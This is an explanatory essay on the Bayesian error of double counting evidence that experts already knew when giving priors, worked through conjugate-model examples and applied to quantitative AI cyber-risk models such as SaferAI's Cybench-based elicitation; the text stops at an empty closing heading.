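# Double counting evidence that experts already knew when they gave their priors

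## What does it mean to update an expert's prior with data?

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a probability estimate, called a prior, and revises it as data come in. Double counting is the error of revising the prior using evidence it already reflects. Clinical trialists have long taken care to avoid this error. It now matters for people who try to quantify the risks of artificial intelligence, because they often get their priors from experts who follow the research closely.

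In a hypothetical example, a security researcher thinks that attackers using a certain AI model have about a 20% chance of completing one step of a cyberattack. A laboratory then publishes an evaluation in which the model attempted that step ten times and failed every time. After reading it, she lowers her estimate to about 7%, which is the right update given how unsure she was at first. A month later, a risk analyst asks her for a starting estimate, and she says 7%. He wants the result to rest on data as well as opinion, so he updates her 7% on the same evaluation and gets 4%, counting the ten failures twice.

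The researcher and the analyst each did something reasonable, but together they counted the ten failures twice. The researcher had already lowered the estimate because of those failures, and the analyst then lowered it again. The resulting estimate of 4% is too low, because it would have taken twenty failures to justify it.

### Why risk models need experts

The researcher's 20% is an estimate of a risk parameter, an uncertain quantity in a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the harm that follows. For cyberattacks, it splits these terms further, which requires estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each tactic the attack requires, and the damage from a successful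 attack.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the numbers would ideally come from incident records or from tests run in close to real conditions, but that the records are lacking and the realistic tests are intractable. Modellers therefore turn to elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from experts. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and an interval around it, so that each answer also shows how unsure the expert is.

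Incidents are scarce partly because people work to prevent them. Falconer, Frank and colleagues, in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, give the example of a company that wants to know the probability that its new security system will fail. A breach would be only one observation, so it would barely change the estimate. The company would probably then change the system, and the old estimate would no longer describe what is installed. With so little data, the final estimate comes mostly from the experts' priors.

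Touzet and colleagues propose Bayesian methods for this situation. The analyst takes the expert's judgement as the prior, updates it with the limited data available (their example is the results of a new model evaluation), and reports the posterior. This is sound if the expert didn't know the results when giving the prior. Otherwise the analyst counts the same evidence twice, as in the opening case.

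### Bayes' rule

Three terms are needed. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of the parameter before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the parameter. The posterior is the distribution that results when the analyst combines the two. Writing θ for the parameter and y for the data, Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y)} \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta).$$

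Updating multiplies the prior weight of each candidate value of θ by how probable that value made the observed data. The denominator only rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

The probability of all ten attempts failing is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 0.11, if the true chance of success is 0.20, and 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.60, if it is 0.05. Updating on the evaluation therefore multiplies the weight on 0.05, relative to the weight on 0.20, by between five and six. Applying the rule to the same failures a second time multiplies it by that factor again, and the algebra does not prevent this.

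### Two models that make the arithmetic easy

For most combinations of prior and likelihood, a computer has to multiply the two numerically. In a few cases the prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, and the update reduces to addition. Risk modelers can do much of their work with two conjugate models, one for a chance of success and one for a yearly rate.

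For a chance of success p, the prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and its mean is a/(a + b). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the likelihood of s successes in n attempts is proportional to $p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$. Multiplying the two means adding the exponents:

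$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+s,\; b+n-s).$$

Successes go into the first number and failures into the second.

The researcher's original view in the opening case was Beta(1, 4), with mean 0.20. This is a vague opinion, with about a 41% probability that the true chance of success is above 0.20 and about a 6% probability that it is above one half. The evaluation then gives s = 0 and n = 10. The posterior is Beta(1, 14), with mean 1/15, or about 0.067, and the probability that the true chance exceeds 0.20 drops to about 4%. Beta(1, 14) is the correct posterior for someone who began at Beta(1, 4) and has seen only this evaluation.

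For a yearly rate λ, such as the number of incidents a year, the prior is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), with mean a/b. The number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. After k incidents in t years,

$$\text{Gamma}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Gamma}(a+k,\; b+t).$$

Suppose an expert's prior for the yearly rate of some kind of incident is Gamma(2, 4), which has a mean of 0.5 a year, and three incidents then occur in two years. The posterior is Gamma(5, 6), with a mean of 0.83 a year. The prior keeps the estimate well below the 1.5 a year that the data alone would give.

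Both models simplify by assuming that all attempts, or all years, are alike. Touzet and colleagues warn that attackers break this assumption because they learn from failed attempts. A model that ignores this learning will understate the chance of an eventual breach. The beta-binomial example also assumes that a laboratory attempt is as informative as one in the field, which gives laboratory attempts too much weight. These problems matter for an AI risk model, but they are separate from double counting, which is easier to see without them.

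### How much a prior is worth

The updating rules suggest a natural way to measure the strength of an expert's opinion. A Beta(1, 4) prior is what the expert would hold if they had started with no information and then observed one success and four failures. Its effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior, is five. In general, the effective sample size is a + b for a beta prior and b for a gamma prior (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019, *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*), so the gamma prior above carries as much information as four years of observation.

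The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, with the two sample sizes as weights. For the beta-binomial model, *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) writes this out as

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n} \;=\; \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} \;+\; \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}.$$

In the running example, the prior has weight 5/15 and the evaluation 10/15, so the mean is one third of 0.20 plus two thirds of zero, which is 0.067 again. A firmer opinion would have moved much less. *Bayesian Inference using Python*, Smith's tutorial on risk assessment, gives Beta(10, 55) as an informative prior for the chance that a component fails to start, which is equivalent to 65 observations. If the security researcher had held this prior about the attack step, ten failed attempts would have lowered her mean only from 0.154 to 0.133.

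Elicited priors can be quite weak. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* describes a trial for a very rare disease in which fifteen experts agreed on a Beta(3.6, 2.1) prior for the remission rate under one of the two treatments. This prior has a mean of 0.63, a 90% interval from 0.30 to 0.91, and an effective sample size of five patients, calculated on the log-odds scale. With a prior this weak, a modest batch of data will dominate the result, whether the analyst enters it once or twice.

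Outside the conjugate models, a prior's effective sample size can depend on the method used to calculate it. Neuenschwander and colleagues took one heavy-tailed prior for normally distributed data and found that existing methods gave effective sample sizes from 33 to 133. To choose among methods, they proposed that after a sample of size N, the expected effective sample size of the posterior must equal that of the prior plus N. The same addition shows the fault in the opening case. The researcher's original opinion was worth five attempts and the evaluation ten, so the total should be fifteen. The analyst's final distribution, Beta(1, 24), is worth twenty-five because it counts the evaluation's ten attempts twice.

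Effective sample size is a limited measure of knowledge because it reflects only how narrow the expert's distribution is, and people tend to give distributions that are too narrow. Falconer and colleagues cite work in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. An expert's prior can therefore have an effective sample size of fifteen attempts because she has absorbed ten attempts' worth of evidence or because she is overconfident, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone.

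### Baseline priors and stated priors

So far, "prior" has meant two things, which differ in the opening example. The baseline prior is what the expert believed, or would have believed, about the parameter without the evidence in question. The stated prior is the distribution she actually gives, whatever evidence it reflects. In the example, the baseline prior is Beta(1, 4) and the stated prior is Beta(1, 14). The baseline prior can be hypothetical, because an expert may never have thought about the parameter until she read the evaluation.

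Double counting is updating a stated prior on evidence that it already reflects. Writing $p_0$ for the baseline prior, an analyst who takes a fully informed expert's posterior and applies the likelihood again ends up with

$$p_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)\,p(y \mid \theta) \;=\; p_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^2$$

up to rescaling. How far this distorts an estimate depends on the strength of the baseline prior and the amount of data, and an expert may also have absorbed the evidence only in part.

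If a different laboratory had run a second evaluation, with ten new attempts that all failed, updating from Beta(1, 14) to Beta(1, 24) would have been correct. The calculation is the same as when the first ten failures are counted twice. Whether it is correct depends on what the expert had read when she gave her prior, and the model usually has no field for that.

So "prior" always means prior to some particular data. Beta(1, 14) is the posterior after the first evaluation and a valid prior for the second. Smith's tutorial likewise requires the prior to represent knowledge about a parameter independent of the data collected for that parameter. An expert can meet this requirement and still be well informed. Experts are consulted for their knowledge, and one who has read every earlier evaluation gives a better prior for the next than one who has read none.

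*Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* describes a paediatric HIV trial whose investigators wanted expert opinion to help them apply results from older children to younger ones. The experts were well informed, since nearly all were researchers enrolling children in that trial or in similar studies. The investigators interviewed them in May 2019, during recruitment and before the older children's results were available, so that the analysis would not use those results twice. *Bayesian trial of adalimumab versus secukinumab for children with juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes a two-day expert meeting held before the trial began, and gives "double counting" as the danger in letting the study's own data shape the experts' contribution. In both cases the experts could use everything they knew, because the investigators consulted them before the data to be analysed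 were available.

The forum post *good if make prior after data instead of before* accepts that changing a prior in response to the data is double counting in theory and in textbook examples, but defends doing so in real problems, where the truth could take many forms and one often cannot tell which of them matter until the data arrive. This is partly right. An analyst who discovers from an evaluation that a model fails in a way nobody had considered does need to add that possibility and give it some prior weight. But the weight should reflect how plausible the possibility was given what was known before the evaluation. If the analyst sets it by how well the possibility fits the results and then also applies the likelihood, the evidence is counted twice.

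The timing in those trials may not be typical. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) quotes the statistician Jim Berger as saying that elicitation typically takes place after "the expert has already seen the data", and asks whether anyone then tells the experts to try to leave the data out. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* reports that when the analysts of a trial on medication errors in primary care asked 34 experts for their priors, two declined because they had already seen the results.

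## How far does counting evidence twice distort a risk estimate?

If the two experts who declined to give priors for the PINCER trial had answered anyway, the error would have depended on how far the results had already moved them. The overlap weight, w, expresses this as a number. An expert with w = 0 gives her baseline prior, and one with w = 1 has moved exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires. Between 0 and 1 she has moved part of the way, and above 1 she has over-reacted. Her stated prior is then

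$$p_s(\theta) \;\propto\; p_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{w}.$$

An analyst who updates this prior on the same data multiplies by the likelihood once more:

$$p_s(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta) \;\propto\; p_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{1+w}.$$

The correct exponent is 1, so the analyst has overcounted the data by w. Real experts might not follow this formula. For example, one might shift her best guess without changing the width of her interval. But the formula is simple enough to show how the error grows.

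Statisticians already use priors of this form. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* describes the power prior, which brings an older trial into the analysis of a newer one by raising the older trial's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses that power, whereas the power in an expert's stated prior describes how she reacted to something she read, and usually nobody knows its value.

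Overlap can also be partial because the expert fully absorbed some of the data and never saw the rest. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) describes a similar mistake in a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) of antibiotics for ear infections. One trial had two groups on long courses, with 178 and 189 patients, and one group of 197 on a short course. The meta-analysts apparently entered the trial as two comparisons and counted the short-course group in both, which raised the total from 564 patients to 761. Senn had little difficulty finding such errors in leading medical journals, but he did not try to estimate how common they are.

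Bayes' rule does not justify multiplying by the likelihood of the same data a second time. As *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) points out, once the data are known, their probability is one whatever the parameter's value, so a second update should change nothing. The analyst gets a different answer only by treating data the expert already knew as new.

### The error in a single estimate

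For a chance of success, the exponent simply multiplies the counts. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the formula for a beta prior, which scales the historical successes and failures by the power before adding them. With the analyst's further update, the result is

$$\text{Beta}\big(a+(1+w)s,\; b+(1+w)(n-s)\big).$$

In the running example w = 1, and the formula gives the analyst's Beta(1, 24), which has a mean of 0.04 instead of 0.067. Double counting distorts the upper tail more than the mean. The probability that attackers succeed more than 20% of the time should be about 4.4%, but the analyst gets about 0.5%, which is about a ninth of the correct value.

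Double counting can move the mean only so far, because the mean always lies between the baseline mean and the observed frequency. If the baseline prior is worth N observations and the data contain n, full double counting raises the weight on the data from n/(N + n) to 2n/(N + 2n). This increase is largest, at about 0.17, when n is about 70% of N. The mean therefore moves too far by at most about 17% of the distance between the baseline mean and the observed frequency. For small probabilities, however, ratios matter more, and if every attempt failed, double counting can cut the mean to nearly half its correct value.

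Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model can carry out a certain attack at all, have no such limit. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose an expert starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. The correct odds are then 5 to 9, or 36%. Counting the evidence twice gives 25 to 9, or 74%, which changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably". With a likelihood ratio of 20, the correct probability is 69%, and double counting raises it to 98%.

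In other cases double counting does not change the best estimate but understates the uncertainty. Suppose the data are normally distributed with a known variance, and the baseline prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value over another. The correct posterior is centred on the sample mean. Updating on the same data again keeps that centre but halves the variance, so the analyst's 95% interval is about 29% too narrow and would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. For other values of w, the variance is too small by a factor of 1 + w.

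In data cloning, which *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013) uses, the analyst deliberately uses K copies of the data and treats them as results from independent experiments. As K grows, the prior loses its influence and the posterior concentrates around the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The posterior variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so the analyst multiplies it by K to correct for the copying. Double counting is equivalent to data cloning with K = 2 and without this correction.

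The same evidence can also be counted more than twice. *State Estimation* (2026) analyses two agents that repeatedly merge their estimates as if they were independent. Both variances fall towards zero, even though the agents only ever received one piece of real data. The paper compares this to the way a rumour comes to be accepted as truth. The variance of a risk model's estimates could shrink in the same way if its experts read each published estimate before giving their priors for the next one.

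### Direction, and what happens over several steps

Double counting moves the estimate further in the direction the evidence points. Counting null results twice understates the risk, as in the running example, and counting alarming results twice overstates it. If eight of the ten attempts had succeeded, the correct posterior would have been Beta(9, 6), with a mean of 0.60, but double counting would have produced Beta(17, 8), with a mean of 0.68. For the yearly incident rate with a Gamma(2, 4) prior, counting the data on the three incidents twice gives an estimate of 1.0 a year instead of 0.83.

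Counting evidence twice makes the distribution too narrow in both directions, in the sense that its effective sample size is too large. It may not look narrow, though. If the prior probability of a yes-or-no event is 1%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise it to about 9%. Counting that evidence twice raises it to about 50%, which looks like uncertainty but comes from overconfidence in the evidence.

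These errors build up in models that multiply probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides an attack into tactics and asks experts for the probability that each tactic succeeds if the previous one did. The model multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Where a tactic requires several techniques, the model multiplies their expected probabilities too.

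Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a Beta(1, 4) baseline and a separate evaluation of ten failed attempts, and the expert's uncertainty about each step is independent of the others. The correct chance of overall success is 0.067 to the fifth power, about 1.3 in a million. An analyst who double counts at every step gets 0.04 to the fifth power, about 1 in ten million. The estimate for each step is too low by a factor of 1.67, and the overall estimate is too low by a factor of about 13. With longer runs of failures at each step, the overall factor could approach 32.

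In this example, counting alarming evidence twice distorts the estimate less than counting reassuring evidence twice. With eight successes in ten at every step, the product should be 0.078 but comes out at 0.145, a little under twice as high as it should be. If the evidence is reassuring at some steps and alarming at others, the errors partly cancel. But a laboratory that finds its model failing at one step of an attack will often find it failing at the others, so it would be unwise to rely on the errors cancelling.

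Cautious inputs cause a similar problem in risk analysis. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, considers a risk that is the product of several independent quantities. If an analyst enters a high percentile for each, the result is a still higher percentile of the risk, and the gap can be substantial. For instance, entering the 95th percentile for each of five lognormal inputs with equal spread gives roughly the 99.99th percentile of the product. Bogen's analyst intends to be cautious, whereas double counting can make a whole chain falsely reassuring without anyone intending it.

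### When the error is small

Double counting sometimes hardly matters. If the evidence agrees with the baseline mean, the estimate doesn't change and only its spread is wrong. A small w or a very firm baseline also limits the error, though the baseline has to be firmer than one might expect. If each step in the chain had started at Beta(10, 55), a prior worth 65 observations, counting ten failures twice instead of once would lower the step's mean only from 0.133 to 0.118, but the product of five such steps would be little more than half its correct value.

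New independent data shrink the error too. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 fresh attempts at the step in the running example and five succeed. An analyst who had double counted the first evaluation would now have a mean of 0.048, compared with 0.052 for an analyst who had not. After 1,000 fresh attempts with 50 successes, the two means would differ by about 1%. An analyst could reasonably ignore the problem for a component that a factory tests every day, but AI risk models seldom get so much data about one unchanged system.

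### Does under-reaction cancel the error?

If people react too weakly to evidence, an expert who has read an evaluation has probably not moved far enough. The analyst's second update can compensate for this, but it brings the exponent closer to 1 only if w is below one half. Leaving the stated prior alone gives an exponent of w, which is too small by 1 − w, while updating gives 1 + w, which is too large by w.

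The table applies this to the two main examples. The correct answers are 0.067 for the attack step and 36% for the yes-or-no question.

| w | Attack step, stated mean | Attack step, after the analyst's update | Yes-or-no, stated | Yes-or-no, after the analyst's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.057 | 14% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 20% | 55% |
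| 0.75 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 27% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 36% | 74% |

The break-even point depends slightly on how error is measured. For the mean in the attack example, it is about 0.58 when error is measured as a ratio. In both examples, if an expert has already absorbed three quarters of the evidence, their estimate is more accurate without another update.

Older experiments suggest a low w. In the standard design, the experimenter describes two urns, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the proportions reversed, then picks one at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but people typically answer between 70% and 80%. In log-odds, where Bayes' rule is addition, those answers correspond to a w between about 0.25 and 0.41. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a review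 first published in 1968, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. That puts w between 0.2 and 0.5, where the second update would help or at least do no harm.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) note in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that under-reaction was far more common than over-reaction in Benjamin's 2019 survey of such experiments, which includes 500 sets of experimental conditions from 21 papers. In pooled results from experiments where both urns were equally likely, people moved on average about 20% as far in log-odds as they should have, or 38% if they were paid for accuracy. But under-reaction was worse with larger samples. After a single draw, people moved about 70% as far as they should have, or 86% with payment, so updating again on the same draw would have made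 their answers worse.

The strength of the evidence matters as well. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found less under-reaction when each observation carried less information. Augenblick and his co-authors suspected that people would over-react if the evidence was weak enough. They showed 500 online participants a single card from one of two decks with different proportions of spades and diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. By changing the proportions, they varied the strength of the evidence from almost nothing to a likelihood ratio of about 20. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative as they were. They began to under-react when about 64% of one deck was of the suit drawn.

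Augenblick and colleagues repeated the card experiment with 500 more participants and unequal starting odds, and found the same pattern. They also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and under-reacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock-option markets showed a similar shift from over-reaction to under-reaction, although the researchers had to infer the strength of the news in those markets from how soon the outcome would be known.

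The curve fitted to the first card experiment gives a w of about 0.79 for the yes-or-no example, where the likelihood ratio is 5. An expert who behaved like the average participant would state 28%, eight points too low. The analyst's update would then raise the estimate to 66%, thirty points too high. The curve does not fall below one half anywhere in the tested range.

This is not conclusive, because an evaluation usually produces a batch of results, not a single card. The same experiment confirmed an earlier finding that people react less to several signals than to one signal as strong as all of them combined, so w for a batch may well be lower. Individuals also differed widely from the average, which matters because a risk model may depend on only a few experts.

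The form of the question can change the direction of the bias. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants given the same information under-reacted when asked to infer an underlying state and over-reacted when asked to forecast a future outcome. Outside the laboratory, Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that over-reaction predominates in surveys of economic and financial forecasts, especially at longer horizons. The model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts over-reaction in complex environments with noisy signals. AI evaluations fit that description fairly well, and many questions in a risk model, such as how many incidents to expect next year, are forecasts. If w is above 1, the stated prior already gives the evidence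 too much weight, and any further update on it increases the error.

A low w may also reflect good judgement. *The importance of being conservative* proves that someone who treats dependent observations as independent is likely to reach odds that are too extreme, and that trusting unreliable data has a similar effect. The security researcher might reasonably think that ten attempts with nearly the same prompt are worth only five independent ones. She would then move from Beta(1, 4) to Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.10. An analyst who treats all ten attempts as independent would read this as w = 0.5. If she is right, the correct estimate is 0.10, and his update to 0.05 is half what it should be.

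Overcounting does sometimes improve predictions. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) examines artificially sharpening a neural network's posterior, which is equivalent to replicating the data and rescaling the prior. The sharpened versions perform well, which the paper treats as a puzzle. Researchers can detect this benefit by measuring how well a network predicts, but a risk analyst with a handful of incidents can't check in the same way whether a second update helped. If he knew w, he could apply only the missing share of the evidence, but experimental estimates of w range from about 0.2 to more than 2, and they come mostly from students and online volunteers judging urns and cards.

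## How does evidence enter AI risk models twice?

The experimenter in an urn experiment knows exactly which chips each participant has seen, but an AI risk modeller rarely knows which results the experts have read. The same result can also enter a model in several ways. For example, developers publish their new AI systems' scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Security experts read these scores, and risk modellers use them to estimate how much the systems would help an attacker.

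### How SaferAI uses a benchmark score

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. With outside security specialists, they applied their methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they first estimated the baseline risk, the risk if attackers got no real help from AI. (This is not the same as an expert's baseline prior.) They then estimated each parameter again for attackers who have AI systems of various abilities.

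The modelers represent an AI system's ability with an indicator, a measurable quantity from which they infer a risk parameter. The indicator is the hardest task that the system can reliably solve on either Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities. For each of about five tasks, the modelers ask experts what the parameter would be if that task were the hardest the system could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them.

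Expert elicitation takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the modellers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the paper's nine models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of five tasks on each of ten parameters, with intervals and reasons. For the other eight models, the modellers used a language model prompted to play five kinds of security expert.

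Cybench results enter this process at several points:

| Stage | How Cybench results enter | Intended effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, which supports treating older attack statistics as nearly free of AI's influence | None directly |
| Choice of indicator | The best systems still scored well below the maximum, so the benchmark could tell systems apart | None |
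| Expert judgement | Experts may know the latest scores when they answer | None |
| Risk from current AI | The modellers enter the score of a leading system | The score selects which of the experts' answers to use |

For the last stage, in late 2025, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. They counted the untested tasks as failures, which lowered the score to about 48%, and assumed that the system could solve the easiest 48% of tasks. The hardest of these for which they had human estimates had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes to solve. They set the indicator to that task and used the experts' answers for it.

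The modellers draw random values from the experts' distributions and run them through the model many times to get a range for the total risk. They never multiply an expert's distribution by a likelihood, so the error in the opening example doesn't occur. Both SaferAI papers mention double counting, but in a different sense, where a model counts the same obstacle to an attack at two steps. To avoid this, the modellers sometimes leave out the step of evading defences because the other steps' probabilities already reflect it.

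### Why a conditional question counts the score once

Each expert gives a conditional distribution p(θ | S = s) for every level s of the indicator S. When the modellers learn that a system has reached level s\*, they use that expert's distribution for that level, p(θ | S = s\*).

Suppose an expert thinks attackers complete a certain step 10% of the time without AI, 20% of the time with an AI system that can solve medium-difficulty tasks, and 35% of the time with one that can solve hard tasks. If the best system can solve medium tasks but not hard ones, the risk model uses 20%. The system's score determines which estimate the model uses, but doesn't change the estimate itself. It doesn't matter whether the expert already knew the score, because the 20% estimate already assumes that the system can solve medium tasks.

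An expert can count the same evidence twice if she anchors on the present. Suppose she knows that current systems can solve medium tasks, and has already raised her estimate of an attacker's chance of completing a step from 10% to 20% as a result. When the modeller asks about a system that can solve medium tasks, she should say 20%. But she might start from today's 20% and treat the ability as extra help. If she thinks it doubles the attacker's chance, she will say 40%. Her answer then counts the evidence of that ability twice, even though nobody has applied Bayes' rule to it a second time.

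SaferAI tries to prevent this by giving experts a baseline without AI to start from, but experts don't always use it as intended. One of the nine gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one parameter. These answers show that modellers can't assume that experts will reason conditionally, though they aren't evidence of double counting.

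The baseline may also come to include AI's effects. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They warn that data on attacks without AI will become harder to get as attackers adopt AI. If modellers estimate the baseline from attacks that already involved AI and then add AI's effect, they count that effect twice.

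A benchmark score can also be counted twice if someone later uses it to update an estimate that was already conditional on it. SaferAI's modellers fit beta distributions to the experts' probabilities, partly because beta distributions are conjugate priors, so a formal update would take one line of arithmetic. Suppose the expert's 20% was the mean of a Beta(2, 8) distribution. An analyst who added Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 solved and 17 unsolved Cybench tasks would get Beta(22, 25), with a mean of 0.47. The analyst would have used the score once to select the expert's answer and again to revise it, and would also have treated solving a Cybench task as equivalent to completing a step of a real attack.

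Neither SaferAI paper does this, but Touzet and colleagues, from the same organisation, propose updating expert judgements with new evaluation results. If an expert has already said what a given Cybench score would imply, that score can't serve as new data, but observations of real attackers using the system could.

### Two proposals for formal updating

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks for judging whether AI has made cyber risk intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities influence which. SaferAI uses one too, but mainly to combine its estimates. The Berkeley group wants modellers to keep updating the network as evidence arrives.

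A Cybench score could inform a node such as the quality of the malicious code that an AI system writes. Where data are scarce, experts would supply a distribution, and the modellers would weight it by each expert's confidence, using the weight as an effective sample size. An algorithm would then update the distribution with any available field data. The paper presents this as a plan for researchers to develop.

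The Berkeley scheme's weighting could make double counting worse, because reading more evidence tends to make people more confident. The scheme would rightly give the security researcher in the running example more weight after she read the evaluation. But if the field data included the same evaluation, its ten attempts would count again. The description of the updating step doesn't include a way to subtract what the experts already know.

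Banerjee and Raju (2026), by contrast, designed CENTRY to monitor an AI system while people are using it and to update its risk estimates continually. CENTRY attributes risk to the AI system's data, hardware and models. It can't observe the risk from each of these directly, so it predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far off the prediction was, and revises its estimates accordingly.

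CENTRY starts from component priors, which express existing knowledge about the data, hardware and models. A Cybench score could enter through the prior for the model component. This would be sound if the later updates used only new interactions. But if someone set the prior after watching the AI system in use, and then fed the same interactions to CENTRY, those interactions would be counted twice. CENTRY's training can also draw on records that link past behaviour to a cause, so a single incident could shape the prior and then appear in both the records and the interaction log.

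More data might not correct this error. Banerjee and Raju warn that it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone how much of the risk comes from each component. They prove that the component ratings are identifiable under certain assumptions. If those assumptions fail, the prior could continue to determine how CENTRY divides the risk among the components, however long it runs.

### How experts come to know the data

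Modellers often supply the evidence that experts use. Murray and colleagues give their experts as much background as possible, including incident reports, historical frequencies and similar past cases. Much of this material also informs the baseline. The background helps experts give sensible answers, but an expert who then agrees with the baseline has not independently confirmed it. They also suggest that incident reports could become indicators once there are enough of them. The same incident could then help set the baseline, appear in the experts' briefing, and later enter the model as an indicator.

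The SaferAI team ran a small test of how strongly such material influences experts. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. One was the chance that attackers run their code on the victim's machines, which the team had raised from their best estimate of 50% to 85%. He suggested 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but he was only one expert, and the team had warned him that some values might be false. The SaferAI modellers acknowledge in their report on the nine models that showing experts a finished baseline may anchor them.

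Experts also read about the evidence on their own. Developers publish evaluation results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new AI system. SaferAI's modellers took Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from its system card because the public Cybench leaderboard was out of date, and an expert who follows AI may well have read the same card. Some experts know more than the card contains; someone who helped run an evaluation, for example, may have seen which tasks the system nearly solved. SaferAI needs experts who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and few people do. It looked for people with a strong record in the field or experience of similar studies. An earlier study had already used Cybench to estimate a single risk parameter, so someone who took part in both studies could bring conclusions from the first.

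Experts are even more likely to have heard of major incidents. The Berkeley paper opens with two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Murray and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign as evidence that AI is already raising cyber risk. It would be hard to assemble a qualified panel that hadn't heard of it.

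Jackson and colleagues later suggest using incidents like these two to test a network, by checking whether it would have predicted them from earlier data. That would be a fair test of a network built before 2025. Anyone who builds one now will choose its structure and probabilities knowing about both incidents, so a correct prediction would be much weaker evidence that the network is accurate.

Group discussion spreads evidence from one expert to the rest. In SaferAI's workshop, for example, the experts discussed the claim that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of listings. All nine experts could then use it when they revised their estimates. SaferAI combines the estimates by drawing from one expert's answers at a time, which amounts to averaging the experts' distributions, so a fact doesn't gain weight just because all nine know it.

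Other ways of combining experts' estimates can count shared evidence more than once. Suppose three researchers all start at Beta(1, 4), read about the same ten failed attempts, and move to Beta(1, 14). Averaging their distributions leaves the mean at 0.067, but an analyst who assumed that each had seen ten different attempts would count thirty failures and arrive at Beta(1, 34), with a mean of 0.029.

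Evidence can also be counted twice when a modeller borrows a prior. The modeller might start from SaferAI's published estimate of the risk from current AI, without realising that a Cybench score helped produce it, and then update it on the same score. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that research groups could share standard components between models. This would save work and make models easier to compare, but each component would need a record of the evidence behind it.

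### Identical, derived and correlated evidence

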